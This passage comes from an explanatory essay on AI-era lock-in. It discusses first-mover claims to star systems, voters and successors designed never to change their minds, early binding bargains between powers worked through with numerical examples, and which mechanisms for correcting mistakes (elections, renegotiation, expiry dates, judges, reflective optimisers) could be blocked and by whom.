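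MacAskill prefers the broader term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". It covers any event that could easily have gone differently, has effects that last for a large part of civilisation's future, and changes how good we should expect that future to be. The term includes cases where rulers could change course but never want to. He estimates, from personal judgement rather than a model, that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

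Goldstein and Salib also doubt that permanent values would matter much, because markets can satisfy people's preferences even when everyone is selfish. They accept that this is less reassuring if things like art and friendship make a life good whether or not people want them. Markets also do little to satisfy the preferences of people who have nothing to trade.

### Claims on distant stars

Under bargaining, agents could make property claims permanent without any constitution. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims one first can keep it indefinitely. The claims could start early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at near light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

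In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Forethought, 2026), Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse examine whether one group could then exclude everyone else. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas note in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners often claim a first-mover advantage in space without explaining what they mean by it. "First mover" could mean the first to build near the sun or the first to reach another star, which are very different.

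A small lead could be decisive near the sun. Suppose A's factories double in number every two months and B starts with the same technology a year later. By then, A has 64 factories for each of B's. If both keep growing at that rate until they run out of sites, A ends up with more than 98% of them.

A faster ship can make up for a late start over interstellar distances. If A launches a ship at 90% of the speed of light and B launches one a year later at 99%, B's ship overtakes A's after travelling 9.9 light years. Only about a dozen stars are closer than that, so A's head start would let it reach very few of the galaxy's stars first.

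To exclude B, A would therefore have to stop it from launching, either by force or by taking so much sunlight and material that B couldn't build ships. Strong defences would help A keep the stars it had reached, but they would also help B protect its launch sites. A first mover is most likely to get everything if attack is easy near the sun and defence is easy everywhere else.

In Hanson's model, such a race wastes resources, but Forethought considers it very uncertain how much, because nobody knows how quickly a group could harvest most of a star's energy.

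Goldstein and Salib are less worried about who gets resources first. Rockefeller and Carnegie captured enormous shares of the oil and steel markets, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and an owner who hoards them encourages others to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, medium-sized property claims to collective ownership, even if people get them by arriving first.

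The comparison with Standard Oil is weaker where there is no central authority, because a government broke up the company. Rockefeller also died, whereas a superintelligent agent might hold its stars indefinitely. Other agents could learn to do more with less energy, but they couldn't invent a substitute for it. Trade would still change some holdings, though A would sell a star only for something it valued more. The final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

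### Voters who never change their minds

Under collective control, members can replace any plan but may be unable to change who votes or how. One answer is that democracy is a "meta-institution", a set of procedures for changing other institutions and its own voting rules. But members will use these procedures only if some come to disagree with earlier members' choices.

That could stop happening once people can design their successors. Suppose 90% of members approve of a practice that is a terrible mistake. If 5% of approving parents' children reject it in each generation, and no family goes back to approving, the approvers lose their majority after 12 generations. If parents design all their children to share their views, approval stays at 90% forever, even if elections continue on schedule and nobody rigs them.

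Members could also make their own views permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who edits himself so that no evidence could change his faith, and political extremists who do the same to prove their loyalty. Ordinary people might do it under social pressure, for example to show that they would never tolerate racism.

Goldstein and Salib think competition could prevent this kind of stagnation. A hermit who avoids unwelcome arguments keeps his beliefs but wins no followers, while a preacher can win followers only by risking a change of mind himself. If open debate tends to favour the truth, moral views should improve over time. But this depends on groups losing something when they avoid debate, and a group with secure territory and children designed to agree with it might lose nothing.

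### When one member changes its mind

Suppose A, B and C each receive 30 units a year and contribute all of them to the common project, so each gets a benefit of 36. After a hundred years, B stops valuing the project and cares only about units it can spend itself, so the arrangement is now worth nothing to B. If the project ended, all three would keep their 30 units, and A and C would each be 6 worse off.

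| Arrangement | Who could stop B from ending the project | What B would have to pay each year | What B would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract with no end date | A or C | At least 6 to each of them | At most 18 |
| Majority voting | A and C together | Between 6 and 12 to one of them | Between 18 and 24 |
| An optimiser that serves the members' original wishes | The optimiser | No payment would work | 0 |
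| An optimiser that serves the members' present wishes | Nobody | Nothing | 30 |

Under the contract, B has to compensate both A and C. Under majority voting, it needs only one of their votes, though the price could rise to 12 if C offers A up to 6 to keep the project going. If the society bans payments for votes, B has to persuade one of them instead.

An optimiser that gives equal weight to the members' present wishes would end the project without B asking, because each unit in the project now brings A and C a combined benefit of 0.8, less than the 1 it is worth to its owner. Ending the project is the best result for B, but A and C lose 6 each and have no way to object. Such an optimiser also rewards the kind of self-editing that D could use to avoid contributing to the project.

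### Agreements that have to come early

Permanence can protect people as well as trap them. A permanent ban on slavery would be good, and in the earlier example, a promise that A could never break would have prevented the war with a rising power. MacAskill notes that someone who fears a fascist takeover may think it reckless to leave the future open. But a fascist could use the same argument against democracy. Permanent rules are easier to justify if people with opposing aims would all accept them before knowing who will win.

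Fin Moorhouse develops this idea in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning all 100 units, and each one's utility is the square root of the units it gets. Winning gives a utility of 10 and losing gives 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 5 for each. A guaranteed 50 units gives a utility of about 7.1, so both prefer to agree now to split the units equally.

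If A's chance of winning is $p$, its expected utility is $10p$, which is the same as it would get from a certain $100p^2$ units. B's gamble is worth a certain $100(1-p)^2$ units. After each has received the least it would accept, the number of units left to divide is

$$100 - 100p^2 - 100(1-p)^2 = 200\,p(1-p).$$

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to divide |
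|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 99% | 98.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

A would accept an equal split only while its chance of winning is below about 71%. If A and B start with even odds but expect to learn next year that one of them has a 90% chance, waiting until then to make a deal would reduce the gain from 50 units to 18. Moorhouse shows in a similar model that two sides who share the same information and reason well should never expect this gain to grow over time.

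Agents with linear utility gain nothing from the deal, because they value an even chance of 100 units as much as a certain 50. This assumes that the contest wastes nothing. If fighting would destroy some of the units, even these agents would prefer to share, for the reason Fearon gives.

This example partly explains why anyone would want a promise stronger than an ordinary contract, a question Goldstein and Salib raise. Once A learns that it would have won, it prefers 100 units to 50 and has an incentive to break the agreement, so the agreement has value only if A can't break it.

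Individuals could make early deals of their own. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will both have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, depending on how much the economy grows. Bob fears ending up with little, while Annie cares only about her average. If they agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units in the good case and she will pay him 8 in the bad one, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob values his new prospects as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

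People could also bet on moral questions, with an AI as the judge. Someone whose resources would do much more good if a particular moral theory is correct could bet on that theory, so that they have more resources if it is. If the theory has a 10% chance of being correct, the bet can multiply this person's expected impact by at most about ten.

The main objection to early deals is that people would give away vast resources before they understood what they were doing. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests restricting such deals to people who pass a test of understanding, and capping the share of their future resources they can commit, for example at 10%.

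A limit like this would preserve much of the benefit. If A and B each promise the other only 10% of their winnings, the winner gets 90 units and the loser gets 10. Each side's expected utility is then about 6.3, nearly two thirds of the way from 5 to 7.1. A small guaranteed share helps a lot because the first few units matter most to whoever loses.

Moorhouse also suggests that a later judge could cancel deals that were unwise given what people knew at the time. The judge would have to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck, because the winner of a contest will always wish it hadn't agreed to share.

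The other major objection is that no higher authority can hold great powers to a deal. They could grow in step, so that neither becomes strong enough to cheat successfully. Each could install AI systems that would damage its own side if it broke the deal, or they could jointly build a neutral military force run by AI. They could also merge some of their functions, as the early members of the European Union did. All of these measures could fail if one side secretly made a decisive breakthrough. Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal is possible but is more hopeful than not.

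Moorhouse's case for these deals also depends on them hurting nobody else. If C had a 10% chance of winning the 100 units, A and B could take that chance away by dividing everything between themselves. A permanent agreement between the two strongest powers is fair to others only if it gives them a share.

### Who could block a correction

Each method of correcting mistakes leaves someone able to prevent the correction.

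| Method | How it corrects a mistake | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Members replace a plan or the people who promoted it | A majority that benefits, or whoever controls membership or the AI |
| Renegotiation | The parties agree on new terms | Any party that prefers the old terms |
| An expiry date | The rule ends unless members renew it | Whoever enforces the rule, by ignoring the date |
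| A later judge | The judge cancels an unwise deal | Whoever chooses or trains the judge |
| An objective that refers to later reflection | The optimiser does what people would want after more thought | The optimiser, if its definition of reflection is wrong |

Elections are the only method in the table that lets dissatisfied members act against a mistake without the consent of those who benefit from it, provided they can win a majority. Elections work badly if the mistake harms only a minority, or if the voters were designed not to notice it.

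Renegotiation lets any agent block changes it doesn't want, including changes that would correct an injustice. If A owns 90 star systems and B and C own five each, A can refuse any change no matter how it acquired its systems. B and C have little to offer in exchange for its agreement.

A law with an expiry date ends unless members vote to renew it. Suppose a society needs a two-thirds majority both to repeal a law and to renew one, and 60% of its members think a law is a mistake. A permanent law would stay in force, but one with an expiry date would lapse. The same rule would let just over a third of members end a law that guarantees C enough to live on, by refusing to renew it. Expiry dates therefore suit grants of power better than protections for the weak.

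They also work badly for power-sharing deals. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, and Moorhouse thinks this may have helped the countries agree to it when they didn't know what the continent's resources were worth. But as with the coalition's temporary term, much depends on who is stronger when the agreement ends. If A and B agree to share 100 units, but the agreement expires after they learn which of them is stronger, neither gains much from making it, and they may spend its final years racing for a better bargaining position.

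An optimiser whose objective refers to later reflection can correct mistakes that no present member has noticed, and no majority or contented owner can veto the result. But if the optimiser misunderstands what reflection means, members can't start a correction themselves. If the founders left C out when they defined whose wishes count, the optimiser would have no reason to act on even a perfect argument from C for being included.
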